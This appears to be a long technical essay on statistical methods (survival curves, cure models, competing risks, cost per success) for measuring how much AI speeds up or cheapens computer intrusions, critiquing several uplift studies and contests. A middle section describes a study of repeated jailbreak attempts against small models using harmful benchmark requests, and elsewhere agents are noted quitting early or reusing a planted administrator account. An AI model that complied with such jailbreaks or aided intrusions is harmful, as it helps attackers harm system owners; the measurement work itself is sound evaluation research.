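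An analyst could run the log-rank test on only the last four hours, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. But anyone who chooses the four-hour mark after seeing the curves has picked the split that makes the difference look largest, so a split is convincing only if the researchers fixed it before the trial. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003) warn in *Survival Analysis Part III* that models used inappropriately may give misleading conclusions. The simplest check here is to plot the two curves.

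The accelerated failure time model is an alternative that measures speed directly. It assumes that access to the agent stretches or shrinks every attempt's time by the same factor:

log T = μ + βx + σε,

where T is the time to compromise, x is 1 for the team and 0 for people alone, μ and σ set the typical time and the spread, and ε is random variation with an assumed distribution. The factor e^β is the time ratio. A time ratio of 0.5 means that the team reaches any given share of successes in half the time.

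The simplest distribution for ε makes T exponential, so the hazard is constant. The mean time is then the total running time divided by the number of successes, which is 58 ÷ 4 = 14.5 hours for people alone and 48 ÷ 8 = 6 hours for the team. The time ratio is 6 ÷ 14.5 = 0.41. With exponential times, the hazard ratio is one divided by the time ratio, which again gives 2.4.

A time ratio is easier to explain to a security manager than a hazard ratio. But the exponential model implies that half of the people working alone would succeed within about ten hours, although the trial stopped at eight hours and nobody working alone succeeded in the last four. Whether that extrapolation is reasonable depends on how intrusion times are actually distributed.

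### The shape of intrusion times

For *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993), researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and City University in London let a small group of final-year computer engineering students attack a network of 22 Unix workstations that other people were using as normal. The students had ordinary user accounts, and the researchers planted no flaws. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had run such an experiment before.

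Olovsson and colleagues proposed measuring security as the probability that a system survives a given amount of attacker effort, which gives a survival curve with effort in place of time. They rejected elapsed time because hours in which nobody is attacking provide no evidence of how well a system resists attack. Effort was to combine the attacker's time, money, skill and experience in a single number, and how to combine them was one of the open questions the pilot was meant to explore.

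The best-known result is from Jonsson and Olovsson (1997). *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are finding their way around and rarely succeed. In the standard attack phase, they work through known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so success becomes rare again. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), describes an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system, and attributes any success in the learning phase mostly to luck.

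Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. Many later models have assumed constant hazards, but this finding covers only the gaps between successive breaches in that phase. Trials measure the time to the first breach, which includes the learning phase.

A model with a single time ratio does not fit when an agent shortens only the learning phase. Suppose people working alone need three hours to learn, then an exponentially distributed time with a mean of four hours to succeed. An agent halves the learning time and changes nothing else, which saves 1.5 hours on every successful attempt. The time by which a quarter of attempts succeed falls from 4.2 to 2.7 hours, a ratio of 0.64, while the time by which nine in ten succeed falls from 12.2 to 10.7 hours, a ratio of 0.88.

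A much larger data set contradicts the exponential shape. Hannes Holm's 2014 paper, *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one. For the time to a machine's first intrusion, a Pareto distribution fitted better. Its hazard is inversely proportional to time, so a machine that has lasted twice as long is half as likely to be compromised in the next day. Holm also found that the time between intrusions on the same machine tended to shorten as intrusions accumulated.

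These data don't settle the shape for trials, because Holm counted time whether or not anybody was attacking, which the 1993 researchers objected to. But the falling hazard has a plausible explanation that also applies to trials. If each machine has a constant hazard but some are much easier to break into than others, the easy ones are compromised first, the hard ones remain, and the hazard for the group declines. The same happens when skilled and unskilled attackers work on one target.

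McQueen and colleagues used a different distribution for each route into a system in their calculated model of time to compromise. They chose a beta distribution, which has a maximum time, for an attacker with a working exploit. For an attacker who must find or write an exploit, they chose a gamma distribution, which has no maximum, because this route may never succeed. They used an exponential distribution for an attacker who waits for a new flaw. They chose the first two distributions by judgment, not by fitting data.

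### Targets that some attackers never break

An exponential model assumes that everyone would succeed eventually, which is often false. A novice who doesn't know a whole class of attack won't find the flaw in eight hours or in eighty. Cancer researchers face the same pattern when treatment permanently cures some patients, and they use a cure model:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t),

where π is the share of attempts that would never succeed and S₀(t) is the survival curve of the rest. In medicine the cured patients are the good news. Here π is the share of attackers whom the target defeats for good.

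Suppose π is 0.3 and the other 70% have exponential times with a mean of four hours. The median solves 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−t/4), which gives 5.0 hours. At eight hours, the share that has not succeeded is 0.3 + 0.7e^(−2) = 0.39, so about 61% have succeeded. An agent that cuts the mean to two hours also halves the median, to 2.5 hours, but its success rate at eight hours rises only to about 69% because it can't exceed 70%.

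An agent could instead help people break targets they would never have broken. For this case, the last row of this table halves π and keeps the speed the same.

| π | Mean time of the rest | Median | Success at 8 hours | Restricted mean at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 hours | 5.0 hours | 61% | 4.8 hours |
| 0.30 | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 69% | 3.8 hours |
| 0.15 | 4 hours | 3.5 hours | 73% | 4.1 hours |

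The faster agent does better on the median and the restricted mean, while the one that opens up new targets does better on the success rate. If a study reported only one of these figures, the ranking of the two agents would depend on which one it reported.

Cure models also show how much a hazard ratio can mislead. In the first two rows, the hazard ratio of the faster agent to the slower one is 2 at the start, drops below 1 after about 4.2 hours and is about 0.34 at eight hours. Yet the faster agent does no worse on any case, and its survival curve stays below the slower agent's throughout. The ratio drops because the faster agent soon finishes the breakable cases, so nearly all its remaining attempts are ones that cannot succeed.

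π is hard to estimate because a trial can't observe that someone would never succeed, only that the curve has gone flat. In the invented trial, six people worked alone from hour four to hour eight without success. The curve is flat over those hours, but a constant hazard with a mean of 14.5 hours would also leave all six without success about 19% of the time. To distinguish slow attackers from those who would never succeed, a study needs more people or a session limit several times longer than the typical successful attempt.

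### A related use: repeated jailbreak attempts

Topol's study of jailbreaks measures time in tries instead of hours. A jailbreak gets an AI model to comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged each reply and counted it as a jailbreak if it fulfilled the request or gave specific steps towards it.

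The third model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen 3, complied with 7% of the requests. Phi-3 Mini, at 52%, differed significantly from both Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 in log-rank tests (p < 0.0001), while the other two did not differ significantly from each other. Phi-3 Mini's weakness was mostly in misinformation, where it complied with 80% of requests, compared with 5% for Llama 3.2 and 15% for Qwen 3. On illegal activities, no two models differed significantly.

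Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over the ten tries, from about 11% of the remaining requests succeeding per try over the first five to about 3% over the next five, as read from the published curve. Topol describes the early tries as a critical window in which the model's safeguards weaken. A mixture of requests explains the figures at least as well, with easy requests succeeding early and leaving those that were hard or hopeless, as in a cure model. The tries seem to have been separate exchanges with the same wording, so earlier tries could not have weakened the safeguards in later ones.

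The judging is a weak point, since the judge disagreed with human labels on 17% of a separate set of 749 cases. Repeating a request also makes a false success more likely. If the judge mistook 2% of refusals for compliance, it would wrongly record a jailbreak within ten tries for 18% of requests that the model always refused. Qwen 3's total of 7% suggests that the judge rarely made this mistake with that model's replies.

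### Attempts that end early for a reason

The survival curve assumes that attempts ending early had the same prospects as the rest. This assumption, called non-informative censoring, is reasonable in Topol's study, where every unsuccessful series stops at ten tries. The log-rank test also needs it, as *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* notes, and so does the Cox model. Hacking attempts often end in ways that violate this assumption.

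Suppose that four of the six people who worked alone and failed in the invented trial had quit after 2.5 hours because they were making no progress. If the analyst treats them as ordinary censored attempts, only four people remain at risk at three hours, and the survival curve falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.4. The estimated success rate is then 60%, although only four of the ten people succeeded.

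The data can't show whether the people who quit would have succeeded. If 40% of participants succeed and another 40% quit, the success rate without quitting would be between 40%, if none of the quitters would have succeeded, and 80%, if all of them would have. It is probably close to 40% if they quit for lack of progress. A study should publish the range, and can narrow it by paying people for the full session so that they have less reason to leave.

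Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the study's aim. If the aim is to find out what people can do with a product as sold, refusals are part of the product, so the attempt stays in the data. A participant who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, switch tools or carry on by hand until the session ends. This is the natural approach for a trial with human participants such as RAND's, where refusals also arose. If an agent working alone refuses and stops, the attempt is a failure.

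If a study aims to measure what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards, testing a version without them is better than censoring attempts at the point of refusal. Censoring assumes that refused attempts would have gone as well as the others, but refusals may cluster on the most openly harmful steps, which may also be the hardest. Where refusals vary from run to run, a real attacker would just start again, so the study should treat the refused runs and the later ones as one attempt and add up their time and cost.

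**An agent declares itself finished.** Agents can stop with most of their allowance unused, as some did in the ARTEMIS study. Stopping is part of how the agent behaves, and censoring the attempt would wrongly assume that the agent might have succeeded later. The attempt should count as a failure lasting to the session limit in the success rate and the restricted mean, but the cost should include only what the agent spent. An agent that quits after 40 minutes of an eight-hour session therefore counts as eight hours in the restricted mean and 40 minutes of computing in the average cost. If operators restart agents that stop, the study has to set the rule for restarting beforehand and log the operators' time.

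If a defender detects the intrusion and throws the attacker out, the compromise can no longer happen in that attempt. Statisticians call the removal a competing event. Treating it as censoring estimates how many attempts would succeed in the unrealistic case where nobody is ever caught, and assumes that the attackers who were caught would otherwise have done as well as everyone else.

Suppose ten agents attack a monitored network. One succeeds at one hour, two at three hours and one at six hours. Defenders catch three at two hours and two at five hours, and one agent reaches the eight-hour limit.

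| Hour | Running | Compromised | Caught | Share with neither event afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With the caught agents censored, the survival curve is 9/10 × 4/6 × 1/2 = 0.3, which suggests that 70% succeed. Only four of ten did. The correct method is the cumulative incidence, the share of all attempts that have ended in a compromise by time *t*:

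F(t) = Σ S(tᵢ₋₁) × dᵢ/nᵢ,

where S(tᵢ₋₁) is the share with neither event just before tᵢ, dᵢ is the number of compromises at tᵢ and nᵢ the number still running. Here it is 1 × 1/10 + 0.6 × 2/6 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.4. The same calculation for detection gives 0.5, and the remaining 0.1 is the agent that ran out of time.

A study of monitored targets needs both the hazard ratio for compromise and the share of attackers who succeed, because an agent may work faster but be easier to detect. Suppose people working alone compromise a target at a rate of 0.1 per hour and defenders catch them at 0.05 per hour. With an agent, they compromise it at 0.3 per hour and are caught at 0.6. The hazard ratio for compromise is 3 in the agent's favour, but after eight hours 47% of the people working alone have succeeded, compared with 33% of those with the agent, because defenders have caught most of the others.

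### Several attempts by the same person

All of these methods treat attempts as independent, but attempts by the same person are not. If each person makes *m* attempts and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the effective number of attempts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if ten people attack five targets each and ρ is 0.3, the 50 attempts contain about as much information on the average success rate as 23 independent ones.

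One remedy is to put the similarity into the model. *Time to first antenatal care visit among pregnant women in Ethiopia* defines a frailty as an unobserved random factor that multiplies the hazard of an individual or cluster. In a shared frailty model, person *i* has the hazard

hᵢ(t) = zᵢ × h₀(t) × e^(βx),

where h₀ is the baseline hazard and zᵢ is the person's frailty, which averages 1 across people. Somebody with a frailty of 2 succeeds at twice the usual rate on every target. The word suits patients better than hackers, since a high value here means a strong attacker. The model estimates how much the frailties vary, and the hazard ratio then compares the arms for people of equal frailty. It needs an assumption about how frailties are distributed, which ten people can hardly test.

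The cluster bootstrap does without that assumption:

1. Draw ten people at random from the ten in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all five attempts of everyone drawn.
3. Calculate the result of interest, such as the difference in restricted means.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

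In a randomised trial, the draw is done separately within each arm. With fewer than a few dozen people, the interval tends to be too narrow.

Runs are also clustered by target. An agent that makes 100 runs at one website gives good evidence about that website but almost none about others. To generalise to other targets, the analyst has to resample the targets, and a study with three targets provides little evidence about others, however many runs it makes. Clustering also matters in the jailbreak study, which sent the same 60 requests to every model. Its log-rank tests ignored this pairing and compared the models as if each had received a separate set.

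## Do people working with AI compromise targets sooner than people alone?

People working with AI probably compromise targets sooner than people alone, at least on easier targets, but nobody has measured the gain well. The methods described so far need a record of every attempt, including the failures. Studies of people hacking with AI have mostly reported how much faster the successful people were instead.

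RAND's trial is the only study in the table below that randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Teams in the contests chose whether to use it. The smallest study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), followed one novice who worked with an agent and compared her times with times that other people remembered.

| Study | Who used AI | Limit | Clock | Speed figure |
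|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Half of 157 people, at random | 8 hours | Start not given in RAND's summary | Finishers 2.2 times faster (novices) and 1.4 times faster (technical) |
| Sperisen and colleagues | An agent with minimal oversight | Not given in RAND's summary | Start not given in RAND's summary | Each challenge in under an hour |
| Hack The Box (NeuroGrid) | 120 teams that entered with agents; 958 entered without | 72 hours | Start not stated | Solvers 1.4 times faster; 4.1 times in the top 5% |
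| *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* | All 41 participants, plus agents alone | 24 hours | Contest time for people, summed running time for agents | Best agent used about a fifth of the time |
| Schachner and Wachter | One novice, compared with 29 survey respondents | None stated | Self-reported hours | Faster than the average on 2 of 5 challenges |

### RAND's randomised trial

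The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had three attack chains, covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The AI groups used leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

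On the easiest chain, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. They describe their completion results as generally not statistically significant. The groups were small, so even the 18-point gap could be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 157 participants were novices, that all of them tried the easiest chain and that about 30% completed it. With 39 novices in each group, a gap would have to exceed about 20 points to be significant.

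The speed results are weaker still. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, though the lack of significance implies a minimum width. An interval for a ratio usually extends by the same factor above and below the estimate, so if the novices' interval includes 1 (no difference), it must also reach at least 2.2 × 2.2, or about 4.8. The technical participants' interval must reach at least 2.0. The novices' result is therefore compatible with no gain and with finishing almost five times as fast. The two intervals overlap, so the trial does not show that novices gained more speed than technical participants.

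Both ratios leave out everyone who failed, which matters a lot when most people fail. Suppose that 20% of novices complete a chain alone and 38% complete it with AI, and that finishers take 5.5 hours alone and 2.5 hours with AI. Finishers with AI are then 2.2 times faster. But the restricted mean over eight hours, which counts each failure as eight hours, falls by only 21%, from 7.5 hours to 5.9. On the harder chains, which almost nobody completed, the restricted mean would be close to eight hours in both groups.

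The true effect on speed could also be larger than the ratios, because AI probably helped some slower people finish and the eight-hour limit excluded the slowest people working alone. With so few finishers, though, chance could easily outweigh either bias.

Refusals added time in the AI groups. Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused by a model, and 40% of those people (about 16) needed three or more follow-up messages. An attacker with an unrestricted model would not lose that time.

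Aguirre and colleagues describe much of the benefit to novices as "onboarding", because it was strongest on the first questions of each chain. They think AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. A person who keeps going for six hours instead of giving up after two has a better chance of success but also a longer recorded time.

### The same challenges with a newer agent

In the follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The models solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 of computing in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. Nearly all the human participants, who had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, had failed to solve the harder challenges.

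The rerun tested AI working almost entirely on its own. It had no participants to assign at random, and a person intervened only when a process hung, so the eightfold speedup doesn't show how much faster people working with AI would be. The models were also newer than in the first trial, and they ran inside an agent that could execute its own commands, whereas the trial's participants had worked with chatbots. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from each of these two changes.

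The university contest gives some idea of how much time people lose by passing messages between a chatbot and a computer. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* reports a median of 23 seconds between a command suggested by the AI and the user's message with the result. At that pace, 100 commands would take about 38 minutes, though part of this is the time the commands need to run. Users rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands, so many of them were mostly relaying text, a step that an agent removes by running commands itself.

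RAND's figures also aren't detailed enough for a precise ratio. Its summary describes the eight hours as time to work on the harder challenges, in the plural, so people may not have had eight hours for each one. The summary also doesn't include the number of runs the agent made or how many failed. "Able to solve" could mean one success in one run or one in five, which would give very different average times.

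Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without cyber expertise can now solve these challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code, though some non-technical users may find the installation daunting. This is plausible because the prompts were simple, but the follow-up did not time people without cyber expertise. A randomised test would give the agent to novices and time them from the briefing, including the installation.

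The times are harder to interpret when one agent reuses another's progress. Suppose the first agent spends 30 minutes creating a hidden administrator account and another 15 reaching the flag. The researchers don't reset the target, and a second agent finds the account in two minutes and reaches the flag 15 minutes later. The recorded times are 45 and 17 minutes, so the second agent looks 2.6 times as fast, but without the account it might have taken ten minutes to break in or failed altogether.

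Researchers can prevent this by restoring the target to a clean state before each attempt. If they notice the reuse only afterwards, they should repeat the run, because they have no recorded time for the skipped steps to add back. A separate test could start every agent on a target that an earlier attacker has already compromised. Sperisen and colleagues point out that this also happens outside the laboratory, when an organisation only partly repairs a system after an intrusion. Agents could compromise such a system faster and more cheaply than they compromise clean targets in benchmarks.

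### NeuroGrid: many teams, no random assignment

The NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 had far more participants than RAND's trial, and its 36 challenges covered nine fields and four levels of difficulty. Teams chose for themselves whether to register with AI agents, although Hack The Box calls the contest the largest controlled comparison of its kind. The 156 teams that did so had to connect an agent to the contest platform, and they may have differed from the 1,337 human-only teams in skill, preparation or commitment.

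A later Hack The Box contest shows that this concern is real. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark used agents, while weaker teams mostly did not. If strong teams are more likely to use agents, teams with agents will be faster on average even if the agents contribute nothing.

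Another bias works in the opposite direction. On "Easy" challenges, an average of 20.1% of AI teams succeeded (about 24 of 120), compared with 5.9% of human-only teams (about 57 of 958). The median solve times compare roughly the best fifth of one group with the best seventeenth of the other. If the two groups had started out equally skilled, the human solvers would have been the more select group, and the comparison would understate how much AI increased speed. The contest data don't show which bias is larger, so the overall figure of 1.4 could be too high or too low.

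The 4.1 figure for the top 5% has the same problems and a smaller sample. Five per cent of 120 AI teams is six teams, and even fewer may have solved a given challenge. If Hack The Box ranked all the teams together, the top 5% would contain 54 teams, but Hack The Box doesn't say how many of them used AI. Because teams reach the top by solving many challenges, the figure describes the teams that did best with AI and doesn't measure the effect of giving AI to the best teams.

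Hack The Box doesn't state when its clock for each challenge started. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025), a study of an AI security contest with 11 challenges, shows how much this can matter. It timed the first success of the same 217 solvers from two starting points. Measured from the start of the contest, the median time was more than six hours, with about 40 solvers succeeding within an hour and 68 taking more than a day. Measured from when they first opened a challenge, the median was 19 minutes, with 158 succeeding within an hour and 11 taking more than a day.

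If times are measured from the start of the contest, a team can look faster because it works on several challenges at once. Suppose a human team solves six challenges one after another, taking two hours on each. Its times are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 hours, with a median of 7. A team with six agents starts all six challenges at the start, and each agent takes two hours. Its median is 2 hours, so it looks 3.5 times as fast, although each challenge took it just as long. The team with agents does finish sooner, which would matter to a defender, but the figure would not show that AI solves a given challenge faster.

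Three published accounts of the same contest give different speed results. Hack The Box says that AI teams were 43% faster across all solving teams, while Help Net Security says that they were marginally slower on average. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, wrote that AI teams completed up to 1.4 times more tasks in the same time, and elite teams up to 4.1 times more. The figure for elite teams can't be right, because Hack The Box gives their advantage in solve rate as 1.69, and the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32.

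The difference between medians and averages may explain the other disagreement. Suppose five AI teams solve a challenge in 1, 2, 3, 9 and 15 hours, and five human-only teams solve it in 2, 4, 4, 7 and 8. The AI teams have the lower median, 3 hours against 4, but the higher average, 6 hours against 5. A few teams that followed their agent into a dead end would produce this pattern, and Hack The Box says that teams without much skill in using AI can lose time to loops and rework. Its report also advises security managers not to dismiss AI's speed because of aggregate totals. If one group has the lower median and the other has the lower average, a report should give both figures.

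Hack The Box has a commercial interest in how readers interpret these numbers. It sells training for people and testing for AI agents, and its report, addressed to security executives, recommends training staff to use AI and practising on current challenges. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and some are unflattering to AI, such as the three challenges that no AI team solved. But the report has at least one error in its counts. It gives the share of AI teams that solved a challenge as 87 of 120, or 73.3%, but 87 of 120 is 72.5%. Outsiders would need each team's time and outcome on every challenge to check the speed figures.

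Other contests add evidence about speed but lack their own comparison groups. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study of six years of contest records, found that the median time to the first hard solve was five minutes in 2026. Nobody assigned contestants to use AI or avoid it, so although AI seems the obvious explanation for such a short time, changes in the challenges or in who took part could also have contributed.

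An early lead can also disappear before a contest ends, so the result of a comparison can depend on when the scores are taken. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), written by the makers of an agent called CAI, reports how CAI performed in a 48-hour contest on industrial systems. After one hour, CAI was slightly behind the average of the top five human teams, with 2,100 points against 2,280. After seven hours it had 11,700 points, 29% more than the human average, and after 24 hours it had 18,900, again 29% more. CAI then paused and scored nothing further, and by the end the human average had reached 19,500.

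### Contests where everyone had AI

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest, all of whom could use an assistant built on three Claude models. The 17 challenges were new, so neither people nor models could look up old solutions. Because the study had no comparison group without the assistant, it can compare different ways of using the assistant but can't show whether it made people faster.

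Participants' experience with AI was strongly associated with their results. Among those with little hacking knowledge but plenty of AI experience, 91% completed several challenges, while 85% of those with neither completed one or none. The least experienced sometimes gave the assistant the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, which took time and seldom worked. The average speed of people working with AI therefore depends partly on how well they already use it, so researchers should measure this skill before timing them.

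The contest's main speed figure is for agents working alone. The organisers ran four agents with three models each on the same challenges. The best combination would have placed second among the human teams, with 4,900 points in roughly four hours of running time, about a fifth of the time the people used. The organisers calculated the agents' times by adding up the running time for each challenge and counting the full budget for each failure, which is better than leaving failures out.

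However, the four-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the study's per-challenge averages. Multiplied by the number of challenges in each category, these averages add up to 881 minutes, or 14.7 hours, for all 17 challenges. The same calculation for computing costs gives $95.28, almost exactly the $95.32 reported for the run, so the two sets of figures seem to cover the same attempts. The four hours may end at the agent's last success and leave out most of the time it spent on the five challenges it never solved. At 14.7 hours, the agent would have used about 60% of the contest's length instead of a fifth.

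The comparison also measures time differently for humans and the agent. It uses elapsed time, including breaks, for the human teams, whose members could work in parallel, but adds up the agent's running time on each challenge. Running the challenges in parallel would have shortened the agent's elapsed time, and excluding breaks would have shortened the humans' time. It isn't clear which correction would be larger.

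In a test closer to real teamwork, the organisers also asked the developers of the best agent to return to its five failures and guide it by hand. The developers solved two, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest. On one challenge, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to open a graphical program on a computer without a display. A person told it to analyse the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested a wider search of the code. These interventions were brief, but the account gives no times for them. The developers also knew in advance which challenges the agent had failed, an advantage that a team in a live contest wouldn't have.

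A contest at the 2025 Cyber Security Awareness Week points in a similar direction. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, counted how many of 16 challenges each team solved in ten days. The 17 teams that directed an AI model step by step solved 2.7 on average. Two teams with autonomous agents solved 5.5, and three that combined the two approaches solved 7.7. But the teams chose their own approach, and the five in the last two groups are too few to generalise from. The paper also gives solve counts rather than solve times, and its averages leave out the 16 of 38 teams that submitted no valid solution.

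### One novice and a survey

Schachner and Wachter give the most detailed account of a single person working with an agent. One of the two researchers, an undergraduate, served as the novice. She had about six years of experience running computer systems but none in hacking contests. She used CAI, the agent framework from the industrial contest, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet models. After practising on other challenges, she attempted five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The researchers then asked people who had tried the same challenges how long they had spent.

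| Challenge | Novice with agent | Average in survey | Survey respondents who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 7 hours | 1.78 hours | 89% of 18 |
| Cyber-Gateway | 1 hour | 0.83 hours | 100% of 7 |
| Nokia | 1 hour | 2.29 hours | 100% of 10 |
| KDF_Dream | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.25 hours | 25% of 4 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4 hours | 7.67 hours | 50% of 4 |

The researchers list these as times to solution, but some include failed attempts. The novice spent ten hours on KDF_Dream without solving it, so that figure is only a lower limit on the time to solution. The survey average for that challenge covers all four people who tried it, at least half of whom failed.

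Her apparent win on the last challenge depends on one respondent, who reported 18 hours. The other two who reported a time averaged 2.5 hours, which is faster than her four hours. Only two of the four people who tried the challenge solved it, so at least one of the three times came from someone who failed.

The respondents are also an imperfect comparison group. They volunteered through the contest's chat server and estimated their hours from memory. About two-thirds had used AI for hacking in some way, so some may have used it on these challenges. The researchers decided against significance tests because a single person can't be treated as a sample or an average.

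The study is more useful for showing how the novice spent her time. On CorpoFeed, she spent about 22 minutes on each strategy, compared with an average of 55 minutes in the survey, but she tried 19 strategies, while respondents averaged about four. She also had to do part of the work by hand because the agent couldn't operate a debugging tool correctly. Time to compromise is the number of strategies tried multiplied by the average time spent on each, so an agent that shortens each try can still increase the total time if it leads a beginner to try more strategies that fail.

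### The missing survival curves

No 2026 trial of people hacking with and without AI appears to have published survival curves or treated unfinished attempts as censored. The closest parallel is in biology, where *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that gave some novices access to AI models and analysed how long participants took on laboratory tasks. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so the researchers treated the times as a rough measure of overall efficiency, not of the speed of any one task. The same caution applies to contest teams that keep many challenges open at once.

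The biology trial also recorded how far people got. The AI group had higher completion at 21 of 22 monitored steps, although AI did not consistently raise the share who finished whole tasks. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the AI group was really ahead. Data on finished tasks alone would not have shown most of this. Hacking trials could also time each step of an attack chain, so that a person who gets halfway in two hours and then stalls still provides data on speed.

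RAND's trial would suit survival analysis because it assigned people at random and its attack chains consist of separate questions that could each be timed. If analysts had the time at which each participant finished or stopped, they could draw a survival curve for every question and compare the arms without leaving anyone out. The curves for the last questions of the harder chains would stay almost flat in both arms, so the trial could detect a gain in speed only in the early questions, where most participants had a chance to succeed.

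## What does one successful intrusion cost?

Like speed figures, cost figures are less informative when they leave out failures. RAND's total of under $20 of computing for all its challenges, for example, doesn't give a cost per success without the number of failed runs.

### What goes into the total

The cost of an attack has at least five parts. Suppose an operator makes ten attempts with an agent and four succeed.

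| Component | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-hours | 20 minutes an attempt, at $60 an hour | $200 |
| Tokens | $2 an attempt | $20 |
| Infrastructure | $1 an attempt for rented servers | $10 |
| Set-up | 5 hours, once | $300 |
| Checking claims | 5 claims of success, 30 minutes each | $150 |
| Total | | $680 |

Each success costs $170, but a study that counted only tokens would report $5. If the same five hours of set-up served 100 attempts, and everything else grew in proportion, the cost per success would fall to $102.50. In its review of ways to measure agents, METR recommends including all costs, such as the cost of running experiments, and not only human time and the agent's computing. METR also cites GDPval, a test of AI on paid work, whose cost measures include the time an expert spends reviewing the AI's output and redoing it when it is bad.

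Token costs depend heavily on the software around the model. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) ran several agent programs on the same ten vulnerability-finding tasks and added up the token costs, including those of failed attempts. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode solved all ten tasks for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. EnIGMA solved five for $21.06, or $4.21 each, and Cybench's agent solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 each. Cybench's agent thus cost more than eleven times as much per success as OpenCode with the same model. Cybench and EnIGMA truncate the history they give the model, which may force it to repeat analysis, but the totals alone can't confirm that this caused the higher costs.

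Methods meant to save tokens can raise the cost per success. One such method, PAgent, cut the cost per success from $2.68 to $1.70 for OpenAI's agent Codex but raised it from $4.21 to $7.74 for another agent, EnIGMA, because the total cost rose 10% while successes fell from five to three.

### Why attempt cost is divided by success probability

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and an attacker retries until one works. On average, the attacker fails (1 − p)/p times before the first success. If a successful attempt costs c₁ on average and a failed one costs c₀, the expected spending is

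c₁ + c₀ × (1 − p)/p = (p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀) ÷ p = c ÷ p,

where *c* is the average cost of an attempt, successful or not. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, gave this ratio its name and used it to compare language models on mathematics and knowledge questions. Their recipe is to run a model several times on a problem with the same prompt and settings, multiply the average number of tokens by their price, add any other charges and divide by the share of correct answers.

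Researchers who test optimisation software already used the same ratio, with computing steps instead of money. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) describes it as the total steps in all runs divided by the number of successful runs, assuming the software restarts after each failure.

Retries in hacking are often not independent. If four people in ten can break a target and the other six never will, a person who fails once will fail again. Dividing the cost of an attempt by 0.4 gives the right cost per success only if a new person makes each attempt. Similarly, dividing by the success rate works for an attacker who moves on to a new target after each failure.

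The cost per success across several targets also depends on how the analyst averages the results. Suppose an agent costs $2 a run and succeeds every time on target A and one time in ten on target B. The costs per success are $2 and $20, which average $11. Pooling an equal number of runs on each target instead gives $4 ÷ 1.1, or $3.64 per success. The $11 average suits an attacker who must get into both targets, and the pooled figure suits one who runs the agent on everything and accepts any success. An attacker who knows that A is the weaker target can attack only A and pay $2 per success.

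Erol and colleagues also include a human expert alongside the models and take whichever is cheapest for each problem. They assume that a qualified expert is nearly always right, so an expert's cost per success is just the pay for one attempt. This may be reasonable for questions that experts wrote, but not for hacking, where skilled people often fail. Analysts therefore need to measure the human success rate just as they measure the agent's.

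Any such cost estimate also goes out of date. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to hard mathematics problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Hacking studies should publish token counts as well as dollar costs so that readers can apply current prices.

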